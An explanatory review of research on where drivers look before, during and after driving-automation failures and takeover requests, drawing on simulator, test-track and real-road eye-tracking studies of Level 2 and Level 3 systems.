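# How drivers' visual monitoring changes after automation failures

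## The driver's monitoring task and the ways automation fails

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves for long stretches while the driver supervises. The driver does this mostly by watching the road, the traffic and the displays that show whether the automation is on, and takes control when the car does something wrong. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this watching "monitoring" and have long asked how automation errors change it.

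Suppose a car is travelling along a motorway at 110 km/h with its lane-keeping and speed control switched on while the driver watches a video on a phone. The painted lines run out at some roadworks, the car's cameras lose the lane, and the car drifts towards a lorry alongside without sounding a warning. The driver looks up, sees the lorry, steers back and puts the phone away. For the next few minutes, the driver repeatedly checks the road ahead, the lane edges, the mirrors and the dashboard symbol that shows the state of the automation.

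The drift is an automation failure, an event in which the automation does not do what the driving situation requires. It is also a silent failure, because the driver had to notice it without a warning from the car. Disengagement occurred when the driver turned the wheel and the automation switched off. Watching the video was a non-driving task. If the driver looked around more often or more widely afterwards than before, that was compensatory scanning, which makes up for automation that now seems less reliable. Whether the driver should have been watching a video depends on the kind of automation in the car.

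### What Level 2 and Level 3 ask of the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 2 and 3, the car does all the steering and speed control but still depends on a person.

In Level 2, or partial, automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. This applies even to hands-free systems. General Motors has sold its hands-free Super Cruise system since 2017, and a company executive quoted in *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (St. John and Householder, 2026) still tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road. It also applies to more capable systems. Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro can handle traffic lights and pedestrians in city streets, but Hogan points out in *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro* that the person at the wheel is still legally driving.

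At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions. The driver may do other things but must take over when the car signals them to, which is called a takeover request. The set conditions can be narrow. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, the Level 3 option that BMW introduced in 2024 worked only on motorways with physically separated carriageways, at up to 60 km/h. Legal liability also tends to depend on the level of automation. S&P Global (2026) notes that it rests with the manufacturer at Level 3 and with the driver at Level 2.

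Level 2 is the level of automation most people can buy in 2026. In China, it came with 70.5 percent of new passenger cars by July, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Level 3 has nearly vanished from European showrooms because Mercedes and BMW have pulled back. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW left it out of the facelifted 7 Series for lack of demand. China, meanwhile, runs a pilot fleet of Level 3 cars on designated routes.

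The driver in the example was therefore breaking the rules if the car was Level 2, but behaving properly if it was Level 3. A Level 2 driver who starts scanning the road after a scare is resuming a duty that applied all along, while a Level 3 driver who does the same is doing more than the system requires and giving up some of the free time that was the reason for buying it.

### Kinds of failure

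Failures differ in what goes wrong and in what the driver has to notice it by. Researchers have studied five main kinds.

- In a silent failure the automation stops doing part of its job and gives no sign of it. The drifting car is the standard example. The driver's only evidence is the movement of the car against the road.
- A missed hazard leaves the automation working normally in every other respect. The car holds its lane and its speed and does not brake for a stopped vehicle or a pedestrian. A glance at the dashboard would be no help, because the display still shows that everything is on.
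- A false alarm is the reverse error. The car brakes or sounds a warning for a hazard that does not exist. The danger lies mostly in what happens next, such as a following driver who does not expect the braking, or a warning that the driver ignores on a later occasion.
- An announced limit comes with a takeover request. The car has reached the edge of the conditions it can handle, and a chime, a light or a vibration asks the driver to resume control, often with several seconds to spare.
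- In an automatic disengagement the automation switches itself off. Some systems sound a warning as they do so. If the warning is faint or the driver misses it, the driver may believe that the car is still steering when nobody is.

Real events can fit under two of these headings at once, and some experiments fall between them. *Are you in the loop?* (Louw and Merat, 2017), a simulator study at the University of Leeds, used an "uncertain" signal. A short tone sounded, the automation symbol changed from green to flashing yellow, and the drivers had to work out whether they needed to intervene. The car in front then either braked hard, sped up or changed lane.

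An announced limit may not be a failure. When a system built for 60 km/h hands back control because the traffic has sped up, it has done what its designers intended. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) writes that people generally understand "failure" to mean performance that falls short of a widely accepted standard or expectation. But it is unclear who sets the standard and who judges whether the system met it: the company's own evaluators, the courts or society at large. It is also unclear where the system ends, because every component can work to specification and the whole can still go wrong through the way the components interact.

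Chiou also worries that, after an accident, the label "automation failure" leads investigators to focus on the technology, while "human performance" leads them to the operator's training, and that neither does much to hold accountable an organisation that already knew how poorly people monitor machines. Chiou was responding to a classification of failures that Skraaning and Jamieson proposed in 2023. Chiou doubts that any such scheme will settle the meaning of "failure", but thinks a catalogue of cases, with labels that may overlap, could help people who test systems.

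A broad definition of automation failure is useful for studying drivers' gaze. A driver who did not know about a limit can be just as surprised by it as by a fault, and the driver's expectation probably affects where they look next more than how an engineer would classify the event. The drawback is that drivers in two experiments on "automation failure" may have experienced quite different events, such as a chime with seven seconds' notice in one and a drift with no notice in the other.

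### Situation awareness

Good monitoring should give the driver situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley gave the term its usual definition in the 1990s, with three levels: perceiving what is around the car, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next. In the roadworks, a driver at the first level sees that the painted lines are fading. At the second level, the driver understands that the car steers by those lines and may lose them. At the third, the driver foresees that the car will drift towards the lorry within a few seconds, and takes the wheel before it does. Plenty of drivers could reach only the first level here, because nobody has told them how the car finds its lane.

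Researchers cannot observe any of this directly. One common method is to freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the driver what is in the lane to the left, whether it is gaining on them and whether they could move over safely. The method's main strength is that the answers are either right or wrong. But they depend on memory, and a driver may have noticed a car, allowed for it and forgotten it. The questions also teach drivers what the experimenter cares about, so they may look harder for those things before the next freeze. A freeze just after a failure also interrupts the recovery the researcher wants to watch.

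An easier method is to ask participants after the drive to rate how well they understood the situation. But drivers who never saw a lorry have no reason to lower their rating for missing it, and drivers who avoided a crash by luck may rate themselves higher because of the outcome.

The third method infers awareness from gaze. It runs continuously without interrupting the driver and works on real roads, so most of the evidence about what drivers do after a failure comes from it. However, it records where drivers look, which is not the same as what they are aware of.

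### How researchers measure gaze

An eye-tracker uses cameras to estimate the direction of a person's gaze many times a second (60 in the Leeds study). Researchers divide the driver's view into areas of interest, typically the road centre, the mirrors, the periphery of the scene and the human–machine interface, meaning the car's displays and controls. Software or a human annotator assigns each gaze sample to one of these areas. An unbroken look at a single area is called a glance.

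The simplest measure is glance share, the proportion of time the driver's gaze spends in an area. A popular version is percentage road centre, the share spent in a region around the road straight ahead. Glance duration is also needed because glance share doesn't show how the driver divided up the time. A driver who spends 12 seconds of a minute looking at a phone has an on-road share of 80 percent whether those seconds came as twelve short glances or one long one. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 370 metres during the long glance.

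Gaze dispersion describes how widely the points of gaze spread, usually as the standard deviation of the gaze angle, calculated separately for horizontal and vertical. A wide horizontal spread can occur when drivers cannot see the road, so it does not by itself show that they are checking mirrors and neighbouring lanes. In the Leeds experiment, Louw and Merat divided 60 drivers into four groups of 15. During 90-second spells of automated driving, one group saw the road normally, one saw it through a light grey filter, one had an opaque grey screen in place of the road, and one had the same opaque screen with quiz questions displayed on it. Drivers clearly looked around more when the opaque screen left them nothing to see. Those answering quiz questions had a more concentrated gaze, directed at the place where the road would have been.

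Gaze transitions, the moves of the eyes from one area to another, add the order of looking. A common way to summarise them is a first-order Markov chain, a table of probabilities in which the chance of each next area depends only on the present one. If n(i→j) is the number of moves from area i to area j, and n(i) is the number of all moves out of area i, the probability is

p(i→j) = n(i→j) / n(i)

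If a driver's eyes leave the mirrors 40 times in a drive and go straight to the road centre 30 of those times, the probability of that move is 0.75. Two drivers with the same glance shares can have very different tables of these probabilities, for example if one looks back at the road straight after checking a mirror and the other looks at the display and then the scenery first.

None of these measures proves that a driver understood what was in view. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) point out in their review, *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, that a person can miss an object even when it falls on the fovea, the small central patch of the retina where vision is sharpest. Drivers have failed to notice changes to traffic signs even after experimenters told them to look for changes. On the road, the same lapse produces "looked but failed to see" crashes, in which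 a driver at a junction looks towards an approaching motorcycle and pulls out in front of it.

Gaze can also understate how much a driver sees. More than 95 percent of the visual field lies outside the fovea, and experienced drivers can hold their lane with peripheral vision alone. Kotseruba and Tsotsos add that this is not a safe way to drive, because people who must rely on peripheral vision respond slowly when the car in front brakes. Still, a driver looking at the dashboard can see some of the road, so an analysis that counts every such glance as inattention is too strict.

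### How drivers look before anything goes wrong

By the time a failure happens, automation has usually changed where drivers look. Researchers call such drivers "out of the loop". Louw and Merat distinguish a physical loop from a cognitive one. Drivers leave the physical loop when they stop operating the controls, and the cognitive loop when they stop following the traffic because they are doing another task or their minds wander. In Louw and Merat's simulator, drivers' horizontal gaze was generally more dispersed during automation than during manual driving on the same motorway. They also cite a review by De Winter and colleagues, which found that drivers of highly automated cars look at the road less often than manual drivers.

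Drivers' monitoring seems to worsen with time when automation is reliable. Boos, Feldhütter and colleagues (2020), in *Mode Errors and Intentional Violations in Visual Monitoring*, tracked the eyes of 30 people during a 60-minute simulator drive. Drivers monitored substantially less in Level 2, and less still the longer the system worked without trouble. The researchers interviewed them afterwards to find out whether they had lost track of which mode the car was in. More than half had known that the car was in Level 2 and that they had to monitor it, but had neglected to do so. Confusion cannot explain those cases, though growing trust in a system that has not yet made a mistake might.

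Drivers' monitoring may start to change well before they have spent an hour in a simulator. In *Supervisory Gaze Behaviour Under Different Automation Durations in Level 2 Driving*, Chouchane, Lee and colleagues (2026) had each of 43 licensed drivers supervise Level 2 automation for either 5 or 15 minutes. They chose these durations to match typical gaps between service areas on Japanese expressways. The drivers had no other task, so any decline in monitoring came from the supervision itself. Each drive ended with a takeover request. The researchers annotated the eye-tracking recordings frame by frame and built tables of gaze transitions between the road centre, the mirrors, the periphery and the human–machine interface.

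The 15-minute drivers made fewer recovery transitions, in which the eyes return from a mirror to the road centre, and reacted more slowly to the takeover request. Chouchane and colleagues interpret this as gaze gradually becoming less organised, rather than a simple loss of attention. That is plausible, and glance share could miss such a change. But finding both results in the same group does not show that the disordered gaze caused the slower reactions, because ten more minutes of boredom could have produced both. With 43 drivers split between two conditions, individual differences could also account for some of the gap.

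Real driving may also differ from simulator driving. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note that the evidence that people drive worse after automation, and that the effects are worse after longer automation, came from simulators, and that nobody knew how far it held in real driving, so they tested 17 participants on a test track. The simulator results agree well enough to suggest, provisionally, that a driver who meets a failure after a quarter of an hour of faultless Level 2 driving is probably already looking back at the road less consistently than at the start, and will be slower to act.

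## Where drivers look in the seconds around a failure

After a failure, drivers take from about six seconds to more than fifteen to watch the road steadily again. In that time they notice that something has changed, look for the reason and put their hands on the wheel. These steps overlap, and the hands usually settle well before the eyes do. Where drivers look in the meantime depends partly on whether and how the car announces the change.

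### The signal, or its absence

The fullest record from ordinary driving is Gershon, Mehler and Reimer's *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*. They studied General Motors' Super Cruise, which works only on mapped motorways and uses a camera to check that the driver is facing the road. Each of 14 drivers from the Boston area had a Cadillac CT6 for a month, after half an hour's instruction in the parked car and an hour's training on the road. Cameras filmed the driver's face, the cabin, the instrument panel behind the steering wheel and the road ahead. In 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on, the system disengaged by itself 265 times, or about once every 21 miles. Coders examined the video frame by frame from ten seconds before each disengagement to ten seconds after. The analysis covered the 187 events in which the driver's eyes and hands were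 visible and Super Cruise had been on for at least ten seconds beforehand.

Every event came with an immediate takeover request. Some followed a fault in the car's sensing or planning, some followed a change in the road, such as the start of a construction zone, and some happened because the driver accelerated beyond what the cruise control could brake for. Gershon and colleagues did not analyse these causes separately. The events were also milder than "failure" suggests. In 89 percent of them, the car fell back to adaptive cruise control, which kept managing the speed, and Super Cruise kept the car centred in its lane until the driver steered. The number of events per driver ranged from none to 52, so a few people supplied much of the data.

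At Level 3, drivers are allowed to look away from the road, so a takeover request may reach them while they are looking at something else. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, tested 30 Volvo employees in this situation on a public road in Gothenburg, at 70 to 80 km/h. A "wizard" in the back seat simulated the automation by driving the car with a second steering wheel and pedals hidden from the participants. Participants could see the wizard's head and shoulders, but were told that the wizard was there as a precaution. While the simulated automation was on, they had no responsibility for the driving and could use a phone or read a magazine. Pipkorn and colleagues class such systems as roughly Level 4, but the driver's role matched Level 3.

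Each participant had four automated stretches of four to six minutes, each ending with a takeover request. A tone sounded, and the words "Autopilot ending" appeared in the instrument cluster above a red bar that shrank over the six seconds allowed for the takeover. To take over, the driver held down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds, while two turquoise bars in the cluster moved toward each other to show progress.

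Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, studied automation failures that came without a warning. (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks.) Thirty people drove in the Leeds simulator at 70 mph, in two automated drives of about 12 minutes with six failures in each. At each failure, the automation switched off without a sound and the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees. The researchers had piloted this shift to make sure it was hard to notice. The dashboard symbol also changed, so a driver who looked there could confirm that the automation was off.

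In both drives, the participants read words aloud from message signs beside the motorway, which kept them looking at the road. In one drive they also played a touchscreen game in the centre console, repeatedly finding the upward-pointing arrow in a four-by-four grid and trying to beat a score. The failures were silent, but the written instructions had warned the drivers that the system would fail from time to time.

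### The first look

In the Gothenburg study, the takeover request drew drivers' eyes away from the road. When the tone sounded, 37 percent of gaze was on the road, 34 percent on phones and other things the participants had brought, and 11 percent on the centre stack, the controls in the middle of the dashboard. One second later only 8 percent was on the road, so more than three-quarters of the drivers who had been looking ahead must have looked away. Most of them looked at the instrument cluster, where the message was.

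Researchers often time how long drivers take to look back at the road after a takeover request, and usually find that it takes two to three seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues argue that this measure makes drivers seem readier than they are, because a driver who glances up at the road may immediately look down again. Within six seconds of a request, drivers in their study looked at the instrument cluster at least twice in three-quarters of cases and exactly once in only 5 percent.

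Where drivers look first also depends on what they were doing beforehand. *Were they in the loop during automated driving?* (Louw, Madigan and colleagues, 2017) used the foggy and blank screens from Louw and Merat's simulator experiment, with 75 drivers in five groups of 15. The fifth group saw the road normally but repeated aloud the last number in a running sequence of digits. After 100 seconds, the screens cleared and the automation symbol flashed yellow to show that the system was uncertain. The researchers recorded whether each driver's eyes settled first on the road centre or on the area above, below, left or right of it.

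To compare the groups they used an index of dispersion. If N is the number of first looks, k the number of regions and Nᵢ the number of looks that landed in region i, then

D = k(N² − ΣNᵢ²) / (N²(k − 1))

The index D is 0 when everyone looks at the same region and 1 when the looks are spread evenly over all five. Suppose 11 of 15 drivers look at the road centre first and the other four each pick a different region. The squared counts add up to 121 + 4 = 125, and D is 5 × (225 − 125) / (225 × 4), or about 0.56. The index describes how much drivers differ from one another, so a high value does not mean that any single driver was scanning widely.

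First looks were most scattered in the two groups given a task, either the quiz or the digits, and fewer of those drivers looked at the road centre first. Most drivers who had sat through light or heavy fog without a task looked there first. Having a task scattered first looks more than fog did. The digits task involved no looking, so this effect does not require drivers' eyes to have been off the road.

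During the first second, the two groups whose screens had been opaque spent a smaller share of their gaze on the road centre than the other groups. By the next second, the groups no longer differed reliably. This is somewhat reassuring about the after-effects of a task, but all these drivers had the road in front of them as soon as the screen cleared, whereas a driver with a phone in the lap has to look up first.

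### The search for an explanation

Super Cruise drivers looked more at the instrument cluster and less at the road just after the system disengaged. In the five seconds before a disengagement, they directed 83 percent of their gaze to the road and 8 percent to the cluster. In the five seconds after, the road's share fell to 68 percent and the cluster's rose to 27 percent. The share for the lap and centre stack, where people keep phones and adjust the music, fell from 5 percent to 2 percent.

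| Where the driver looked | Before: share | Before: seconds | After: share | After: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 83% | 4.15 | 68% | 3.40 |
| Instrument cluster | 8% | 0.40 | 27% | 1.35 |
| Lap and centre stack | 5% | 0.25 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Mirrors and side windows (the remainder) | 4% | 0.20 | 3% | 0.15 |

On average, drivers looked at the cluster for almost a second longer, and about four-fifths of that time, 0.75 seconds, came from looking less at the road. A car at 110 km/h covers about 23 metres in 0.75 seconds. That is modest if the car is still holding its lane, but it would matter much more in the drift towards the lorry, where the whole event might last three seconds.

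Drivers' looks at the road also became shorter. About one in seven lasted at least 6.6 seconds before the disengagement, while afterwards about one in seven lasted at least 1.8 seconds. Looks away from the road did not get reliably longer, and looks at the instrument cluster averaged less than a second both before and after. Drivers were glancing back and forth between the road and the cluster without looking at either for long.

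Across all 187 events, the number of gaze shifts between areas rose by 44 percent, from 845 in the ten seconds before the disengagement to 1,218 in the ten seconds after. Shifts from the road to the cluster rose from 262 to 412, and shifts from the cluster back to the road rose from 156 to 503. The counts in the two directions differ, presumably because some looks at the cluster began before the disengagement and ended after it. Shifts from the road to the lap and centre stack fell from 99 to 54, which suggests that drivers stopped whatever else they were doing.

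Eye movements from the road to the mirrors fell from 103 to 93. Because drivers made many more eye movements overall, the share from road to mirrors fell from 12 percent to under 8 percent. Drivers looked between fewer places, and nearly all of the extra movement was between the road ahead and the car's display, so a count of transitions alone could be mistaken for compensatory scanning. Whether neglecting the mirrors is dangerous depends on what the driver has to do next, since steering round an obstacle requires them and staying in the lane hardly does.

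Gershon and colleagues think the drivers were looking for the reason for the disengagement or checking what state the automation was in. That is a sensible interpretation, although cameras cannot show why drivers looked where they did. The coding complicates it slightly because the "instrument cluster" area included the region of the steering wheel, so a driver who glanced down to take hold of the wheel counted as looking at the cluster.

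Drivers also looked more at the display after silent failures, when nothing had prompted them to. In the simulator drive without the arrows game, the display's share of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) rose from 19 percent in the ten seconds before the failure to 33 percent in the two seconds after. The road's share fell from 75 to 64 percent. In the drive with the game, the display's share rose from 9 to 25 percent and the road's from 34 to 54 percent, because the drivers were looking back up from the touchscreen. They hardly looked at the side mirrors. Louw and colleagues suggest that these drivers had little capacity left for the surroundings while they worked out what the automation was doing and began to take control. The display area included the steering wheel, as with Super Cruise, and also the driver's lap. The road area included the rear-view mirror, so the figures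 don't separate out checks of the traffic behind through that mirror.

Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, had 34 people supervise a Level 3 car in a simulator in eastern France, with no other task to do. Compared with manual driving, drivers taking over looked less at the scene through the windscreen, about nine times as much at the tablet that displayed the car's status, and between three and four times as much at the rear-view mirror, according to the researchers' statistical model. The multiples are large partly because manual drivers spent very little time looking at the tablet or the mirror. The result counts against any simple rule that drivers forget the mirrors during a takeover. These drivers may have had attention to spare for the cars behind, because they had been free to follow the traffic throughout and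 the car's requests to take over were part of a planned route.

### Hands on the wheel, eyes back on the road

Before a disengagement, Super Cruise users had both hands off the wheel 78 percent of the time and both hands on it only 3 percent of the time. The hands-free share was still about 75 percent five seconds before the disengagement, and it fell to 21 percent shortly afterwards.

Drivers who had both hands off the wheel when the request came took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for drivers with at least one hand on it. At 110 km/h, the difference is about 18 metres of road. Gershon and colleagues caution that this difference should be interpreted with the system's design in mind, because the system kept steering until the driver did. The times therefore measure when drivers chose to steer and may overstate how long they would have needed in an emergency. Drivers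 also chose when to keep a hand on the wheel. If they did so where the road looked difficult, they may have been more alert at those moments anyway, and having a hand on the wheel would explain only part of the difference.

Gershon, Mehler and Reimer timed drivers' recovery on the same drives in their journal article *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* (2023). The share of drivers with a hand on the wheel levelled off 1.5 seconds after the disengagement, but their gaze only began returning to the road after 6.1 seconds. So for more than four seconds, the typical driver was holding the wheel but still looking down at the cluster more than usual. Takeover time, the standard measure of how quickly people recover from a failure, would have ended well before that period did.

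The gap was wider in Gothenburg. Drivers had six seconds to take over, and in that time the median share of gaze on the road was 34 percent. Over the next nine seconds they looked less at the instrument cluster and more at the road. The road's share settled only from 15 seconds after the request, at a median of 71.3 percent, nearly the same as the 71.4 percent for the same drivers when they drove the route manually. Pipkorn and colleagues compare this with the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds across 129 studies and with the seven seconds that experimenters most often allow. At either point, some of the Gothenburg drivers would have been in charge of a moving car while still looking at the road less than a manual driver does.

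The time a driver needs depends on where they were looking when the request came. Pipkorn and colleagues compare their result with an earlier simulator experiment in which Merat and colleagues told drivers to watch the road during automation. When the requests came at fixed intervals, about 70 percent of gaze was on the road centre five seconds later. When the car handed back control because the driver had looked away for ten seconds, the share after five seconds was 58 percent, and it took 15 to 20 seconds to reach 80 percent. Much of the Gothenburg delay may therefore come from having to turn away from a phone or a magazine, which a Level 2 driver who obeys the rules never has to do.

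Practice did not change this pattern much. The Gothenburg drivers looked at the road for 35 to 37 percent of the takeover period on each of the four requests, though four requests in an hour may be too few for people to learn what the tone means and stop reading the message. The silent-failure drivers resumed control faster with practice, in 2.21 seconds after the first failure in a set and 1.57 seconds after the third. They seem to have learned to expect the nudge and steer sooner, but in an exploratory analysis, their gaze did not differ from one failure to the next.

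All 30 of those drivers took back control after every one of the 360 silent failures, but the arrows game made them slower and less accurate. Average takeover times were almost certainly 2.18 seconds with the game and 1.49 seconds without it. The article prints these figures the other way round, but its abstract and discussion both say that the game slowed drivers down. In 50 cases the centre of the car left its lane before the driver had switched the automation back on, and 35 of those came in the drive with the game. The share of gaze on the display stayed high for about six seconds after a failure. From about five seconds, some drivers were already turning back to the arrows while others were still dealing with the failure. Louw and colleagues warn that drivers on a real motorway would probably be slower, because they do not expect their car to fail several times in 12 minutes.

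The order in which drivers looked at things may also matter for crashes. In two of the six events in the 75-driver experiment, the car ahead braked hard three seconds after the alert, and the driver would hit it about three seconds later without reacting. Nineteen drivers crashed in the first of these events. In the first two seconds after the alert, about half of their fixations were on the road centre, where the car ahead was. For drivers who avoided the crash, the share was 70.5 percent in the first second and 84 percent in the next. In the third second, it rose to 97 percent for the drivers who went on to crash and fell to 71.3 percent for the others.

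Louw and colleagues interpret this as a late, sudden shift of attention and recommend that cars direct drivers to a hazard at least six seconds before a collision. The comparison was made after the fact, with only 19 people in the crash group, and those drivers may have differed in other ways, such as trusting the system to brake. Six seconds may also not be enough, since the drivers in this study had roughly that long and a quarter of them crashed. However, their alert indicated only that the system was uncertain and did not direct them to the car in front. Only four drivers crashed in the second braking event.

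### When the driver chooses the moment

Takeovers in everyday driving are mostly calm, and the driver starts them. In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) grouped 214 takeovers from Super Cruise and 525 from Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, by how the car moved in the following ten seconds. All 16 drivers were men. In the largest group for each system, 143 takeovers for Super Cruise and 324 for Autopilot, the car was travelling at about 100 km/h and barely changed speed or direction. About 40 percent of these gentle takeovers came within a minute of an exit or a smaller road. A driver who switches the automation off because an exit is coming up knows why it is off and doesn't need to check the dashboard for the reason.

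Morando, Gershon and colleagues studied Tesla drivers switching Autopilot off in *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (2020), then built a statistical model from 290 of these events in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*. Drivers looked more at the road and less at things unrelated to driving after they switched Autopilot off than before, according to a passage from the research quoted in Engadget's *Tesla drivers become 'inattentive' when using Autopilot, study finds*. With Autopilot on, 22 percent of looks at the lap or the centre stack lasted more than two seconds. The figure for manual driving was 4 percent, according to *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds* on the car-sales site Cars.com. Drivers did not make up for the extra time spent looking away from the road with longer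 looks back at it.

Tesla drivers looked at the road more after a calm takeover, while Super Cruise drivers looked at it less after the system disengaged by itself. Surprise probably explains part of the difference, but the Tesla drivers also had to look ahead because they had returned to full manual driving. After most Super Cruise disengagements, the car kept controlling its speed and centring itself in the lane until the driver steered, so looking down was less risky.

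### How far the display is responsible

Drivers may look at the dashboard after a failure because they need to know what the automation is doing, or because the warning appears there. Separating these explanations would require moving the warning while keeping the failure the same, which none of these studies did.

The Gothenburg results suggest that the interface design influenced where drivers looked. The tone made drivers look for its meaning, which was shown in the instrument cluster. The shrinking red bar and closing turquoise bars then gave them further reasons to look back at the cluster, and most did. In the 75-driver simulator experiment, the most striking change was in the view through the windscreen, as the fog cleared. Most of the drivers who had been sitting in fog with nothing to do looked at the road first, even though a dashboard symbol began flashing at the same time.

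Drivers seem to look at the display after a silent failure because they need information. The car gave no message or sound, yet the display's share of fixations rose by 14 to 16 percentage points. The drivers had felt a nudge or seen the car start to wander, and they checked the dashboard to find out what it meant. But they had a strong reason to look there, because they had been told to switch the automation back on after each failure and only the dashboard symbol showed its status. Drivers still seem to need the display when the car uses sound. The car in Cai and colleagues' simulator used spoken messages, tones and lights along with text, and its drivers still looked at the tablet far more during takeovers than in manual driving.

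Most likely, a failure makes drivers want to know the state of the automation, and the layout of the car determines how far from the road they have to look to find out. If so, designers can shorten the search but probably not eliminate it. Gershon and colleagues call for displays that drivers can take in quickly. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest a head-up display, which projects the message onto the windscreen so drivers would not have to look down at the cluster. They expect drivers to look back at the road sooner with it, but warn that a driver facing forwards may be reading the message instead of watching the traffic ahead. An eye-tracker that counts any look through the windscreen as a look at the road would record both as the same.

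## Drives with errors compared with drives without

An automation error could also change how a driver behaves for the rest of the drive. A driver who has just seen the car miss a hazard has reason to trust it less and watch the road more. Errors might therefore make drivers more alert and more aware of their situation, at least for a while.

Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024) make this claim most directly, in *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*. They compared drives with and without automation errors and concluded that drivers had higher situation awareness in the drives with errors. Their experiment gives fairly good evidence that drivers in those drives looked ahead more and at a game less. It gives only thin evidence that they checked the surrounding traffic more, and hardly any that they knew more about that traffic.

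### How the experiment worked

Participants sat at a desktop simulator with three monitors and supervised a simulated Level 3 car, which followed a set route at 35 mph. A voice prompt told them when to start playing Tetris on a tablet beside them. When they had to take control, a voice said "Takeover" and the game paused. If they did not do so within seven seconds, an alarm sounded and the car stopped.

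Each participant completed two drives of about 15 minutes, in an order that varied between participants. In the drive without errors, the car made four correct takeover requests, for hazards such as pedestrians crossing, a bus stopping suddenly or a construction zone. In the drive with errors, the car made correct requests at the first and fourth events, gave a false alarm at the second, and missed the hazard at the third, making no request. Both drives had four events, which makes this a better comparison than one between a drive with failures and an uneventful drive.

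Avetisyan and colleagues also split the participants into two groups. The high-risk group watched videos of automated cars malfunctioning and then drove in simulated fog. The low-risk group watched videos of automated cars anticipating hazards that people might not notice, and drove in sunshine.

Participants rated their situation awareness from 0 to 3 every 30 seconds when prompted by a phone, which gave about 30 ratings over a 15-minute drive. An eye-tracking headset recorded fixations on the centre, left and right monitors, the game and the odometer. The odometer display also contained the symbol that showed whether the automation was on. The researchers recruited 67 people and excluded 23 because of sensor or simulator malfunctions, leaving 44.

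### What changed in the drives with errors

Participants rated their awareness higher in the drives with errors (F(1,56) = 5.313, p = 0.025, partial eta squared = 0.087). If errors had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in 40. Errors accounted for just under 9 percent of the variation in ratings that remained after setting aside the other factors.

Their gaze differed as well, and by these statistics more strongly than their ratings did.

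| Gaze measure | In drives with errors | F | p | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations on the centre screen | More | 10.786 | 0.003 | 0.319 |
| Length of those fixations | Longer | 9.077 | 0.006 | 0.283 |
| Dispersion on the centre screen | Wider | 4.657 | 0.042 | 0.168 |
| Number of fixations on the game | Fewer | 8.423 | 0.008 | 0.268 |
| Length of fixations on the odometer | Longer | 4.698 | 0.041 | 0.170 |
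| Dispersion on the odometer | Wider | 6.817 | 0.016 | 0.229 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The researchers found six effects of errors among 15 gaze measures. If they tested all 15, they should have expected about one false positive at the usual threshold of 0.05. One of the two results with p-values just above 0.04 could easily be a fluke. The changes are also consistent with each other, since drivers who spend less time looking at the game must spend more time looking elsewhere.

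The longer looks at the odometer resemble the dashboard glances that other researchers recorded just after a disengagement. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that participants who had noticed a hazard before the car reacted looked there to see whether the car would react, or to check that the automation was off after they had taken over. Both explanations seem likely.

### Looking ahead or looking around

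The wider dispersion is unlikely to reflect a broader scan of the traffic scene, which is how Avetisyan and colleagues interpret it, because they calculated dispersion as the average distance between gaze points *within a single fixation*. Their software counted a look as a fixation only if the gaze stayed inside one degree of visual angle, which is about 1.75 metres at a distance of 100 metres, or roughly the width of a car. Dispersion on this measure would increase slightly if a driver's eyes followed a pedestrian across the road or if the eye-tracker were noisier, but not if the driver kept checking the neighbouring lanes.

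Looks at the left and right monitors would be better evidence of wider scanning. For those monitors, Avetisyan and colleagues report effects only on dispersion (p = 0.028 on the left and p = 0.047 on the right), and these came from the risk condition, not the errors. They also write that participants checked the surrounding traffic more often in the drives with errors, but this appears to be based on the number of fixations on the centre screen. Drivers therefore seem to have compensated by looking ahead more often, with little sign that they looked more widely.

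The risk condition is hard to interpret because the high-risk and low-risk groups differed in both the videos and the weather. Their ratings of perceived risk also did not differ significantly, so the fog may have affected the participants' gaze without making them feel much more at risk.

Looking mostly ahead may still have been the right response, because all four hazards (a pedestrian crossing, a bus, a construction zone and a police vehicle on the shoulder) appeared in front of the car. A participant who learned from the missed hazard where to expect the next one would have learned to watch the centre screen. Participants might have looked to the side more if the automation had failed to notice a car overtaking in the next lane.

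### How many people the results come from

The statistics do not match the 44 people whom the researchers say they kept. For an effect that compares two conditions, partial eta squared depends only on F and the second degrees-of-freedom figure, d:

partial eta squared = F / (F + d)

This can be turned round to find d when a researcher reports only the other two numbers, as Avetisyan and colleagues do for gaze:

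d = F × (1 − partial eta squared) / partial eta squared

For the number of fixations on the centre screen, d is 10.786 × 0.681 / 0.319, or about 23, and the other five gaze results in the table also give 23. When two groups of people each do both drives, d is the number of people minus two, so the gaze results seem to come from about 25 people. The awareness ratings (d = 56) seem to come from 58 people, and the trust ratings (d = 62) from 64.

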